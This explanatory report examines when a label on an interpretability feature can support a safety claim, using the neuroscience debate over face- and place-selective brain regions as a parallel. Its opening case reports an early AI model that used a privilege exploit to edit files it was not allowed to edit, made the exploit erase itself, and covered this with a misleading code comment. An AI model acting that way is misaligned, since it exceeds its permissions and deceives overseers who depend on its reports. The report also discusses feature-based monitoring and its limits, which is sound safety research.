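# Selective activation and representation: when a label on a model feature supports a safety claim

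## Units, directions, labels and the claims a label can make

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal activity. Much of this work consists of naming parts of the network. A researcher finds a part that becomes active on certain inputs, looks at what those inputs have in common, and gives the part a name such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "code syntax" or "deception". These names are useful because a large language model has too many parts to describe one at a time, but they imply more than the researcher has observed. A part that is active on texts people call deceptive does not necessarily represent deception, and some conclusions about whether a model is safe depend on whether it does. Neuroscientists have debated the same question for decades about areas of the brain that respond most to faces or to places.

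An early version of the language model Claude Mythos Preview needed to edit files that it had no permission to edit. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and it wrote the code so that the exploit would disable itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave an innocent reason for this, that it would make later file comparisons tidier. While the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit, an internal feature whose label concerned concealed or deceptive actions was active. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model takes such activity to indicate that the model was aware its actions were deceptive. The model may well have represented what it did as concealment, but the text of the episode is ambiguous, so this conclusion depends in good part on the labelled feature. Whether the feature can support it depends on what the label means and how it was assigned.

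### The parts that researchers label

A neural network processes an input in layers. At each layer, its state is a list of numbers called the activation vector, with one number for each unit. A unit is one artificial neuron (in a brain, one recorded cell). Early interpretability work mostly labelled single units. A property can also be spread over many units, so researchers now also label directions, which are weighted combinations of units. The activation of a direction is how far the network's state lies along it.

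Take a layer with only three units, in the state **h** = (3, 1, 2), and a direction **d** = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The activation of **d** is the projection of **h** onto it:

**h** · **d** = (0.6 × 3) + (0 × 1) + (0.8 × 2) = 3.4

A very different state, (1, 7, 3.5), also gives 3.4, so the activation of one direction leaves out most of what the layer is doing. The direction (0.8, 0, −0.6) is just as legitimate as **d**, and it gives 1.2 on **h**. The arithmetic yields only a number, so a person or, often, another language model has to supply the name.

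In this report, a feature is a unit or direction that researchers treat as one item to interpret, whether or not it represents anything. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who survey what interpretability can borrow from neuroscience, use a stronger definition: "meaningful and interpretable neural representations". Under that definition, anyone who calls something a feature has already assumed that it represents something.

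Most named directions come from one of two tools. One is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. The researcher picks the property in advance, collects inputs for which the right answer is known, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The probe predicts the state of a particular square on the board from the model's activations. When the classifier is linear, its weights are a direction.

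A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts with no property in mind. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, often many thousands, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

**h** ≈ a₁**d**₁ + a₂**d**₂ + a₃**d**₃ + …, with nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂, a₃ … equal to zero

The SAE computes each amount with its own weights, so the amount may differ from the plain projection above. The directions it learns come without labels. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features, someone usually labels a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and naming what they share. Those inputs cannot count as evidence for the label, because the label was chosen to fit them.

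Researchers can also ablate a feature, which means removing or silencing a unit or direction to see what changes. In the toy layer, subtracting 3.4**d** from **h** leaves (0.96, 1, −0.72), which has no component along **d** and is unchanged in every direction at right angles to **d**.

Researchers steer a model by adding or subtracting a multiple of a direction while the model runs, to see what changes. Adding 2**d** to **h** gives (4.2, 1, 3.6) and raises the activation of **d** from 3.4 to 5.4.

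### Four claims

Someone who says "this is the concealment feature" may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it says of a feature labelled "concealment" | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Response claim | The feature fires more for concealment than for other things, in the inputs tested | Activations on fresh inputs of both kinds, apart from the examples that suggested the label |
| Content claim | The feature tracks concealment itself and not a correlate, a property that usually accompanies it | Inputs in which concealment and its likely correlates come apart |
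| Use claim | Later processing relies on the feature as information about concealment | Interventions whose effects fit that reading better than its rivals |
| Safety claim | The feature's being active, or silent, tells us something about the model's conduct or dispositions | A link between the feature and the model's own conduct in the setting at issue, with known rates of false alarms and misses |

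A response can predict a property without representing it if the response tracks something correlated with that property. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an experimenter who shows apples to a participant, records brain activity and looks for a response that represents ripeness. Suppose, to sharpen the paper's example, that half the apples are red and ripe and the other half are green and unripe. A response that tracks only colour will then predict ripeness perfectly. No analysis of those recordings can show that the response tracks colour rather than ripeness, because ripeness never varies among apples of the same colour. The experimenter needs a different variety of apple, one that can stay green when ripe. Among green apples of that variety, the colour response gives no information about ripeness.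 In symbols, I(s; r | n) = 0, where s is ripeness, r is the response, n is the colour, and I is the information that r gives about s once n is known.

Concealment tends to appear with other properties that a feature could respond to instead. Code that hides something often deletes files, and prose about hiding something often uses words like "quietly" and "unnoticed". A feature that responds to file deletion would pass a response test for concealment if the comparison texts contained no innocent deletions.

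Even if the content claim holds, the system may not use the signal. Pohl and colleagues imagine a brain area that merely receives activity spilling over from the area the brain actually uses. Recordings there would reveal how ripe an apple is, but the area would have no part in the decision to eat it. Something similar occurs in artificial networks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to evidence that models encode linguistic properties their training task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the information matters for behaviour. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, notes that researchers have taken a successful probe to show the quality of a representation, or how readable or extractable some information is. None of these shows that the model uses the information.

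A use claim is a claim about what a signal is used as. If silencing a signal changes behaviour, that helps support a use claim, but it isn't enough to establish one. For example, silencing the colour signal may well stop the participant from choosing ripe apples, even though the brain was using the signal as information about colour rather than ripeness.

The opening case depends on the last step, from use to safety. A language model that summarises a spy novel has to keep track of who is hiding what from whom. A concealment feature could satisfy the first three claims and be active throughout while the model was only reading about concealment. Anthropic's monitoring accounts for this by setting aside groups of transcripts in which a feature fires because the model is reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. Even when the model is acting, the feature might concern someone else's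 concealment, or might represent that an action evades a check without representing that evading it is wrong. Treating an inactive feature as reassuring also requires assuming that it would have fired if the model had been concealing something.

A label for concealment also depends on what it would mean for a language model to conceal something. He and colleagues take deception as their worked example and ask for a formal definition of lying and deception that applies to an AI system. They judge that interpretability research has concentrated on which circuits implement such behaviour and has left more basic questions like this one relatively unexplored. Without a definition for the case in hand, it is hard to say which inputs should count for or against the label.

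### Two senses of "represent"

In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle distinguish two senses of "represent". In the lower-case sense, a system represents whatever information its states encode. In the capital-R sense, it represents only the information it uses in perception or behaviour. In their example, experimenters can tell from the pattern of activity across face-selective neurons whether a person is looking at a house or a chair. If that activity contributes nothing to recognising houses and chairs, the neurons represent them only in the lower-case sense.

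The lower-case sense is very easy to satisfy. Prince and colleagues count even the pixels of an image as a representation of this kind. By the same standard, a transcript's text represents any concealment that a good enough classifier could detect in it, even before the model has processed a word. So "the model represents its action as concealment" can be true in this sense without mattering for safety.

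Prince and colleagues also show that measures of the first sense can miss differences in the second. They used one layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to predict the average response of one person's fusiform face area (FFA), a patch of visual cortex that responds more to faces than to other things. They fitted the prediction once with ridge regression, which spreads weight over many units, and once with a lasso restricted to positive weights, which concentrates weight on a few. The two versions did about equally well on 1,000 new images. The researchers then silenced the 1% of units with the largest weights in each version and measured which of 1,000 object categories the network became worse at recognising. The correlation between the two sets of deficits was only 0.149. Several of the categories most impaired by silencing the lasso's units, such as trombones, had pictures with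 faces in them, whereas silencing the ridge regression's units impaired categories such as container ships and poles.

The result comes from one participant and one layer, and some disagreement was to be expected because the two methods distribute weight so differently. No one compared the deficits with those caused by brain damage. Still, the result clearly shows that two accounts can predict a region's activity equally well and imply different functions for it.

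### What philosophers add

Philosophers generally require more than encoded information before they call something a representation. In *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) lists four things the word can mean: (1) a person's thoughts and experiences, (2) patterns of activity that vary with something of interest, (3) anything that plays a certain functional role, such as carrying information for a user, and (4) a general scheme for mapping contents onto physical configurations. The reader of the opening case starts with an activity pattern, the second meaning, and ends up attributing a functional role to it, the third. The word "aware" suggests the first.

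A variable can be decodable from a system's internal states without playing any functional role in its behaviour. For this point, Hu and colleagues cite a 2019 philosophy paper by Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein on the limits of decoding in brain imaging. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* is the fullest attempt to turn the philosophical conditions for representation into tests for language models. Under its three criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

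Probes supply the test for the first criterion. The information that activations **h** carry about a property Z is

I(Z; **h**) = H(Z) − H(Z | **h**)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | **h**) is what remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected error, on the usual cross-entropy measure, cannot be smaller than the uncertainty that remains. If Z is a yes-or-no property with one bit of uncertainty and a probe has an expected error of 0.2 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.8 bits about Z. The guarantee runs one way only. A bad probe may just be a bad probe.

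Harding proposes testing the second criterion with a form of ablation, in which one reduces the information about Z in every form that later layers could plausibly read, leaves the activations otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. It is hard both to reduce the information in all of those forms and to leave the rest of the activations unchanged.

The third criterion is that an internal state can be wrong about what it represents. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can be wrong about a part of speech, so that later layers treat the noun as a verb. A correlation alone cannot be wrong in this way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains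 that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's influential account, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true, so a theory that equated representing with carrying information in this sense would leave no room for error.

Suppose the concealment feature fires on an innocent file clean-up. Either the label is wrong and the feature tracks file deletion, or the label is right and the feature has misrepresented the clean-up as concealment. If a defender of the label is always allowed to choose the second explanation, no counterexample can count against the label.

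Scientists have no settled convention for when to say that a brain area represents something. Favela and Machery (2024), in *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, report surveys of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, one of which asked whether the FFA misrepresents when a house activates it. Across the surveys, respondents were more willing to say that a brain area "responds" to something or "carries information" than that its activity is "about" something. On average, they were uncertain whether to accept descriptions of the second kind, including those that mention representation.

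Harding includes the third criterion because representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for whether something is a representation can do without it. That is a fair theoretical objection, but it matters less to someone checking a label, who still has to decide whether the label is wrong or the feature is in error. Harding's account suggests a way to decide, because it holds that an incorrect representation leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. If later layers treat the innocent clean-up as they treat real concealment, there is a case for calling the firing an error. If they treat it as an ordinary deletion, the label should be dropped.

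### Faces, places and the same inference

Neuroscientists faced this problem first. The fusiform face area (FFA) responds more to faces than to other objects, and the parahippocampal place area (PPA) responds more to places. Researchers named both regions for those responses, just as they name features in a language model. But faces are also round, and a set of face pictures will share other visual properties that most pictures of tools or houses lack, so a strong response to faces fits more than one account of what a region does. Some researchers think such a region does processing dedicated to its category, while others think it is one part of a general map of visual features and the category happens to fall there. Pohl and colleagues use the FFA as their standard example because researchers have studied all the questions Pohl and colleagues consider relevant: whether its activity carries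 information about faces, whether other things also drive that activity, whether the response survives changes in position and lighting, and whether the rest of the brain uses it.

Hu and colleagues draw the same parallel between research on brains and research on artificial networks. In their account, neuroscientists first proposed that single cells that respond to faces explained how the brain represents objects. Work on populations of cells then moved attention to information that many cells carry jointly. Stimulation and inactivation experiments showed that face-selective cells contribute to face perception, but not what those cells compute. Research on image-recognition networks followed much the same course. Researchers found units that seemed to detect particular objects, then learned that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance to the task. They later found by intervention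 that some of the units they could interpret did have a function.

Hu and colleagues draw six principles from this, numbered from zero.

0. What researchers find depends on how they measure it.
1. The choice of what to explain things by, be it a unit, a direction or a whole circuit, is a hypothesis to test.
2. Information that someone can decode is distinct from information that the system uses.
3. Showing that a component matters is distinct from showing what it does.
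4. Knowing what the components do is distinct from knowing how they work together.
5. Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions and models, and go back to their first choice of component in the light of it.

The first principle concerns an assumption that all four claims share, that the labelled unit or direction was the right thing to label. The second distinguishes what a feature represents from whether the system uses that information, and the third is the lesson of the silenced colour signal. The principles help determine whether a system uses the information it represents, but they help little in telling a category from the properties that usually come with it, which is the question that has divided researchers on faces and places.

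## The dispute over face- and place-selective brain regions

### The founding experiments

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. These changes follow changes in nerve cell activity. In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) used fMRI to compare people's responses to faces and to assorted common objects. In 12 of 15 people, they found an area of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, that was significantly more active for faces.

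This comparison could not establish much by itself, because faces differ from assorted objects in many ways. People may attend to faces more closely, faces belong to living things, and telling two faces apart means distinguishing members of one category, whereas a kettle and a chair belong to different ones. Kanwisher and colleagues therefore used the comparison only to locate the area in each person, then measured its response in further comparisons with groups of five people. The area responded more to faces than to houses, which also form a single category, and more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands, which are also human. It responded more to two-tone pictures of faces than to scrambled versions. It still responded more to faces than to hands when participants had to match successive pictures, a task that required attention to both. Kanwisher and colleagues concluded that they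 could reject explanations based on attention, on fine distinctions within a category, or on a general response to people and animals.

These are good controls for the rival explanations they address, but they do not rule out a response to visual features that faces share, such as a round outline, which houses and hands lack.

Epstein and Kanwisher (1998), in *A cortical representation of the local visual environment*, found the corresponding region for places, a patch of parahippocampal cortex that responded strongly to scenes, weakly to single objects and not at all to faces. The response to empty rooms was as strong as the response to the same rooms furnished, and more than twice as strong as the response to the furniture alone on a blank background. The response fell when they rearranged the surfaces of a room so that these no longer enclosed a coherent space. They proposed that the region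 encodes the geometry of the surrounding space.

This design comes closer to testing a content claim because it separates scenes from one of their usual correlates, the objects in them. The evidence suggests that the PPA responds to spatial layout, a property, which differs slightly from the category named in the label "place area". Later researchers found that the PPA also responds more strongly to fine detail, which is another possible explanation for its response to scenes.

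### Information in the weaker responses

Kanwisher and Epstein had looked for the area that responded most strongly to a category. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, argued that the smaller responses elsewhere carry information too. They compared this with colour vision, where small responses in the cells that distinguish yellow from blue determine whether a red thing looks more orange or more violet.

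They scanned six people who looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images. They divided each person's scans into even-numbered and odd-numbered runs, and for every category they took the pattern of response across the voxels of ventral temporal cortex whose activity differed by category. To check whether the pattern for chairs differed reliably from the pattern for shoes, they asked whether

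r(chairs even, chairs odd) > r(chairs even, shoes odd)

where r is the correlation between two patterns. If so, the comparison counted as correct. Guessing would be right half the time. In one participant the two face patterns correlated at 0.81 and the two house patterns at 0.87, far above the correlations between faces and houses. Over all participants and categories, 96% of comparisons came out correct.

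That figure could have depended entirely on the strongly responding voxels. So for each pair of categories, Haxby and colleagues excluded every voxel that responded most to either of them, and accuracy fell only to 94%. They also tested only the voxels that responded most to faces. From the pattern across this small region, they could still identify the category 83% of the time, and accuracy was better than chance for everything except shoes. In the larger region that responded most to houses, accuracy was 93%.

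The patterns also did not merely reflect the brightness or contrast of the photographs. In data from an earlier experiment with faces, houses and chairs, the patterns for photographs matched those for line drawings of the same category, again with 96% accuracy even without the voxels that responded most.

Haxby and colleagues concluded that the FFA and PPA are part of a more extended representation of all objects, rather than dedicated to faces and places. Kanwisher replied that the brain does not necessarily use the information an experimenter can decode from a region. In their review *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher and Yovel (2006) still held that face perception has its own cortical network, shared with few if any other functions.

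The reply is sound. Haxby and colleagues acknowledged a similar difficulty. They had found no part of the region that lacked information about several categories, so it was unclear how brain damage could impair the recognition of faces in particular. But the reply applies just as much to the original evidence for the face area. The larger average response to faces is also a measurement from a scan, and showing that perception depends on it requires other methods, such as stimulating the region.

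Pattern analysis may not distinguish between the two accounts of how information is laid out in the brain. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a computer model on photographs from an earlier fMRI study and ran the same kind of analysis on its object-encoding layer. The results agreed both with those of Haxby and colleagues and with those of a 2002 study by Spiridon and Kanwisher that had seemed to contradict them. If one model can produce both sets of findings, neither set provides much evidence about which organisation the brain has.

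### A map of visual features

Haxby and colleagues proposed that the cortex contains a map of "attributes of form" but could not specify the attributes. Image-recognition networks later provided candidates. A network such as AlexNet distinguishes a thousand kinds of object, and its late layers describe every picture with a long list of values for the same features, with no separate branch for faces. The current version of the feature-map view builds on these lists in five steps.

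1. Run a large set of pictures through the network and record the activation vector at a late layer. In AlexNet this has 4,096 numbers, so each picture becomes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.
2. Find the directions along which the points spread out most. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this. The first principal component is the direction of greatest spread, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it.
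3. Look at what changes along these directions. Bao and colleagues (2020) found that the first two corresponded roughly to animate versus inanimate and to stubby versus spiky, that is, compact versus having long protrusions. The two axes divide objects into four quadrants, and faces fall in the one for stubby, animate things.
4. Model each cell's response as *r* = **c** · **f**, where **f** is the picture's position in the space and **c** is the cell's preferred axis, which points from the pictures that drive it least towards those that drive it most.
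5. Lay the cells out so that neighbours have similar axes. Cells whose axes point towards the stubby, animate quadrant then form a cluster, which a scanner will show as a face patch.

Suppose a made-up cell has the axis **c** = (0.6, 0.8), where the first number is for animacy and the second for stubbiness. Its responses, relative to its average, would be as follows.

| Picture | Position **f** | Response **c** · **f** |
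|---|---|---|
| Face | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Alarm clock | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| Standing horse | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| Ladder | (−2, −2) | −2.8 |

Anyone who recorded from this cell would call it a face cell, and the response claim would be true, even though the cell's response to every stimulus follows one rule that has no term for faces.

Bao and colleagues studied macaques, whose inferotemporal cortex does much the same job as the human regions above. They found the map repeated three times along the visual processing pathway. They also used the map to predict the tuning of uncharted parts of the cortex, which would not have been possible from the known face and body patches alone.

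Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, tested whether the last step yields patches. They fitted a 20 × 20 sheet of artificial units to AlexNet's late-layer activations for 50,000 photographs. The fitting pulls each unit's preferred pattern towards patterns that real photographs produce and keeps neighbouring units alike, without using categories. Face-selective units clustered in one part of the sheet and scene-selective units in another. The face cluster lay mostly in the zone that preferred animals, and the scene cluster mostly in the zone that preferred inanimate objects, as in the human brain.

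They then tried distorted pictures that people cannot recognise but that keep the texture and rough form of an animal or object. These produced almost the same division of the sheet into animal and object zones as the originals did (a correlation of 0.93). Earlier imaging had found a matching division in people. A zone labelled "animate" may therefore be responding to textures and curves that animals tend to have.

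Unlike human brains, the model formed no separate cluster for bodies, and it formed a compact cluster for cars, which researchers have not found in humans. It does show that face and scene patches could form from a smooth map of general-purpose visual features, which had been only a conjecture, but it does not show how the patches in human brains actually form.

### The map in human brains

*Mapping object space dimensions* (Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers, 2025) points out that in the pictures used to make the original map, all the faces were stubby and most of the bodies were spiky. Shape and category varied together, like colour and ripeness in the apple example, so a region tuned to stubby animate things would have given similar results to a region tuned to faces.

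Kidder and colleagues describe two fMRI studies that looked for the map in people. One found regions selective for each of the four quadrants, but these overlapped heavily with the known face and body areas, and the map did not clearly repeat. The other used new pictures in which every category included both stubby and spiky examples. It found strong effects of category and animacy in object-selective cortex but only limited effects of shape, and concluded that shape has no special role in organising the region.

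fMRI is slow, however, and could miss a signal that lasts a tenth of a second. Kidder and colleagues therefore showed the same 52 pictures to 20 people while recording electrical activity from the scalp (EEG), which follows changes from one millisecond to the next. They measured shape as P²/(4πA), where P is the length of an object's outline and A its area. A circle scores 1 and a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide scores about 3.9. They also showed each picture as a plain silhouette, which keeps the outline and removes everything inside it.

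Classifiers were most accurate at distinguishing stubby from spiky objects about 93 milliseconds after a picture appeared, animate from inanimate objects at about 118, and one category from another at about 125. With ordinary pictures, accuracy peaked at about 57% for shape and 61.5% for animacy (chance was 50%). With silhouettes the order reversed, with peaks of about 63% for shape and 56% for animacy. A classifier trained to separate stubby from spiky using only animate objects also worked on inanimate ones, so the shape signal does not depend on category.

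This helps explain why the macaque and human results disagreed. When a picture has enough detail to show what an object is, the human brain registers whether the object is stubby or spiky only early and briefly. A scalp recording mixes signals from much of the brain, so it provides little information about what happens inside the FFA. Like Haxby's patterns, it shows what someone can decode. The two-axis map seems to fit the first moments of seeing an object fairly well but the human cortex as a whole poorly.

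### One axis or two?

The feature-map view could be right even if its two axes are misnamed. Its more basic claim is that a face cell responds to every image, face or not, according to the image's position along a single preferred axis. If so, an experimenter could find that axis using only pictures of clocks and shoes, then predict how the cell responds to faces. Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in macaques and found that a cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how face-selective it was. Doshi and Konkle note that the features networks learn for general object recognition could account for these cells.

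That is a difficulty for the view that a face cell's weaker responses to objects are noise. But predicting that a cell will fire more for faces than for objects is easier than predicting which faces will make it fire most, and a dedicated face system would matter most for telling faces apart.

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, measured the two things separately. They recorded from face patches in macaques while the animals looked at 1,525 human faces and 1,392 non-face objects for 150 milliseconds each. They found 310 responsive cells in a patch called ML and 153 in a patch further forward called AM. Only a little over half the cells in each patch met their threshold for face selectivity, so the label "face patch" describes a tendency.

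They described every picture by 60 principal components of a late AlexNet layer. For each cell, they fitted one preferred axis to its responses to objects and another to its responses to faces. If the cell uses a single axis for both, the two fitted axes should match. They compared the axes in the 151 ML cells for which both could predict responses to new pictures.

Over the response as a whole, the cells' object and face axes did not agree. Nearly all the object axes pointed towards the quadrant where faces lie, as the feature-map view holds, but the face axes of the same cells pointed in many different directions. A cell's object axis did not help predict which faces it preferred. To check whether an axis fitted to objects would fail on faces simply because they look so different, Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on artificial AlexNet units, which have a single axis by construction.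 In those units, the two axes were correlated.

When they repeated the analysis in 20-millisecond windows, they found that a cell's face axis lined up with its object axis from about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared. After that, the face axis diverged, and in the two main dimensions of the space it often reversed. This happened clearly in 62% of cells in ML, and somewhat later in 57% of cells in AM. The object axis stayed the same throughout.

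The reversal changes how a cell responds to differences among faces. Before it, the made-up cell in the table responds at 2.8 to a face at (2, 2) and at 3.5 to one at (2.5, 2.5), which lies further out in the face direction. After its face axis reverses, the cell responds less to the second face than to the first. Shi and colleagues interpret this as subtracting what all faces have in common. At the same time, the cells became tuned to combinations of finer properties, such as eye spacing together with chin shape.

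To see what the change does, they reconstructed the faces from the recordings. The early responses gave more recognisable reconstructions with few cells, but the late responses gave better ones with many. A decoder trained on one period failed completely on the other. They conclude that the cells first detect a face and then switch to a code for telling faces apart.

### What the switch settles

This result partly supports both sides. For the first 100 milliseconds, face cells behave as the feature-map view predicts. Vinken and colleagues did not analyse how tuning changes over time, so their finding is compatible with a later change. After 100 milliseconds, a single axis no longer describes the cells, and they treat faces differently from everything else, as the domain-specific view requires. The switch closely resembles the "gate" that some supporters of that view had proposed, a check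 that something is a face before detailed processing begins.

The best evidence for the gate is that the amount of firing does not trigger the switch. Pictures of animals without visible faces produced stronger average responses than some faces did, but no switch followed. The switch did follow some degraded faces, even though the cells responded to them fairly weakly. This matters for labels on model features too, because in these cells the later change in the code is a better guide than high activation to whether the input is a face.

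Shi and colleagues say they have resolved the debate. That seems too strong, partly because the old question now applies to what triggers the switch, which could be a visual feature that nearly all faces share. Human and monkey faces triggered it reliably, dog faces variably, and objects that merely look like faces more weakly. This pattern would fit a face detector that is less reliable in hard cases, but it would also fit a detector of something correlated with faces. They also found weaker and less consistent switches in many cells outside the face patches, triggered by those cells' preferred stimuli. If switching is common in this part of the cortex, faces may be the clearest case of a general mechanism.

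The evidence that the late responses support face discrimination is also indirect. They contain more of the information needed to tell faces apart, as shown by a decoder that does better with them, but Kanwisher's objection to Haxby applies here as well. The monkeys only had to look at a fixed point and did not have to tell faces apart. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort suggests that the switch might instead reflect a change in how the brain organises what it sees, or in conscious experience. Shi answers that these could be descriptions of the same event at different levels.

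### Attempts to reconcile the two views

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) proposed a compromise that they call contrastive coding, after a method of training networks on unlabeled photographs. The network receives altered copies of a photograph, such as two different croppings, and learns to give them similar activation vectors while giving different photographs dissimilar ones. Prince and colleagues argue that units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words emerge without labels because they help to distinguish the great variety of images.

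Such units would be specialised in what they do, even though no special mechanism produced them. The word "dedicated" can describe either a region's function or its origin. A feature-map theorist can accept a dedicated function, and even expect that silencing the face units would harm face recognition most, as long as the origin is general. Doshi and Konkle offer some support for a general origin. When they fitted their sheet to networks trained in this label-free way, similar zones appeared, though less cleanly than with a network trained on categories. It remains a hypothesis that the brain learns by anything like this method.

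van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, looked for a compromise in the brain data. They used fMRI recordings from four people who had each seen about 10,000 everyday photographs, and broke the activity of each area down into a set of dimensions:

response of a voxel ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

Each w measures how strongly the photograph activates a dimension, and each h is how much that dimension contributes to the voxel. Neither can be negative, so dimensions can only add to one another. The aim is similar to that of a sparse autoencoder.

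Van Dyck and colleagues found eight dimensions in the FFA that were consistent across the four people. They included faces, groups of people, bodies and animals, but also food and text. A few face dimensions should have been enough if the FFA dealt only with faces. The PPA had ten dimensions, among them the openness of a scene, transport and people. The most face-selective voxels used about as many dimensions as the others, so multiple tuning was not confined to weakly selective voxels at the edges of an area. Most dimensions formed distinct clusters within an area and also appeared elsewhere across the visual cortex. For example, the dimensions from the FFA helped to predict activity in body-selective areas.

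This is good evidence against the idea that the FFA's response is a single scale of "faceness", but weaker evidence about what the dimensions represent. To name each dimension, van Dyck and colleagues showed 38 people the 20 photographs that activated it most and asked what they had in common. They then chose among the suggestions using a model that relates images to text, which scored each suggestion on the whole set of photographs. This is more careful than the way researchers usually label SAE features, but like the usual method, it does not separate things that usually appear together, such as food, tables and people in everyday photographs. The eight dimensions also captured only about a third of the variance in the FFA. Van Dyck and colleagues accept that the dimensions may arise from simpler visual features at a scale fMRI cannot resolve.

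Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, think both camps start from a mistaken premise. They accept that the category effects are robust, but attribute the apparent boundaries to the small number of categories in most experiments. Using a large public set of fMRI recordings, they first compared a face-selective region's responses to nine face concepts and nine object concepts, and found the usual gap between the two groups. When they plotted all 720 concepts in the set in order of response, the responses changed gradually, with no step, and the top ten concepts included animals and body parts as well as faces.

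They propose that relevance to behaviour organises the region. Suppose someone jogging in a park meets a woman with a dog on a lead. To get past them, the jogger needs to know where the woman is looking, how tightly she is holding the lead and whether the grass is wet. If the jogger wants to stop and pet the dog, its temper matters more and the grass hardly matters. The useful information comes from faces, objects and surfaces together, and its importance changes with the goal. On this account, the FFA is part of a system for social interaction and responds to faces because they are so important for that interaction.

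Some otherwise puzzling findings fit this proposal. Areas reported to be selective for food lie near areas that respond to tools, and Ritchie and colleagues point out that people handle both food and tools in stereotyped ways. When people learned to read fonts made out of pictures of faces or scenes, those pictures came to produce stronger responses in areas already associated with reading. But the proposal is harder to test than its rivals, because almost any response could count as relevant to some behaviour unless researchers specify the behaviour and properties beforehand. A related worry is that relevance depends too much on context to allow generalisations. Ritchie and colleagues respond by tying their proposal to broad classes of behaviour, such as navigation and handling objects. They acknowledge that each of the large datasets they rely on used only one task, so those data cannot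 show responses changing with a person's goal.

### What each position predicts

The positions now overlap so much that many experimental results would fit several of them, though each still makes at least one distinct prediction.

| Position | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific view | Some stage of processing starts only for faces, whatever other visual features a picture has | Faces switch the code; animal bodies without faces do not. The exact trigger is unknown |
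| Feature-map view | A cell's responses to non-faces predict its responses to individual faces throughout | Fits the first 100 milliseconds and fails afterwards |
| Detection, then discrimination | The code switches when the viewer sees a face in an ambiguous picture | Objects that look like faces cause a weaker switch; what the monkeys saw in them is unknown |
| Contrastive coding | Learning to tell images apart is enough to produce specialised face units | Holds in networks; untested as an account of how the brain develops |
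| Multidimensional tuning | The most face-selective tissue is also tuned to several separate properties | Found with fMRI in four people |
| Behavioural relevance | The same pictures produce a different map of selectivity when the viewer's goal changes | Attention alters responses, but the experiments did not use natural behaviours |

In The Transmitter, Doris Tsao, a co-author of the macaque study, calls the prediction about ambiguous pictures very strong. Her group hopes to train monkeys to report when they see a face, which would allow the picture to stay the same while what the animal sees in it changes. This could separate a response to faces from a response to the picture's visual features, at least for the switch in what the animal sees.

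The disagreement between the domain-specific and feature-map views is harder to define, because it depends on which visual features the map may include. If the map includes only animacy and stubbiness, the feature-map view makes risky predictions, some of which have failed. But if the map has thousands of dimensions, one direction in the space may separate faces from everything else almost perfectly. A cell tuned to that direction would be consistent with both views of what it represents. The views would then differ only over how the cell came to be tuned that way and whether specialized processing follows. To test the feature-map view, researchers therefore have to fix the list of visual features in advance and find non-faces that score as highly on it as faces do.

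## Measuring selectivity and what one firing tells you

Everyone in the dispute over faces accepts that some cells respond more to faces than to other things. But researchers measure this selectivity in several ways, and a unit that looks highly selective on one measure can look almost unselective on another. Even a good score does not show how likely a feature's category is to be present when the feature fires. That depends partly on how rare the category is, and safety claims often concern rare categories.

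### Measures of selectivity

A standard measure is the selectivity index. If *a* is a unit's average response to a category and *b* is its average response to everything else, then

index = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Averages of 30 and 10 give an index of (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5. An index of 0 means the two averages are equal, and an index of 1 means the unit responds only to the category. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* applies this formula to face cells in monkeys. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* applies it to units in image-recognition networks and counts a unit as face-selective if the index is above one third, which means the unit responds more than twice as strongly to faces as to objects.

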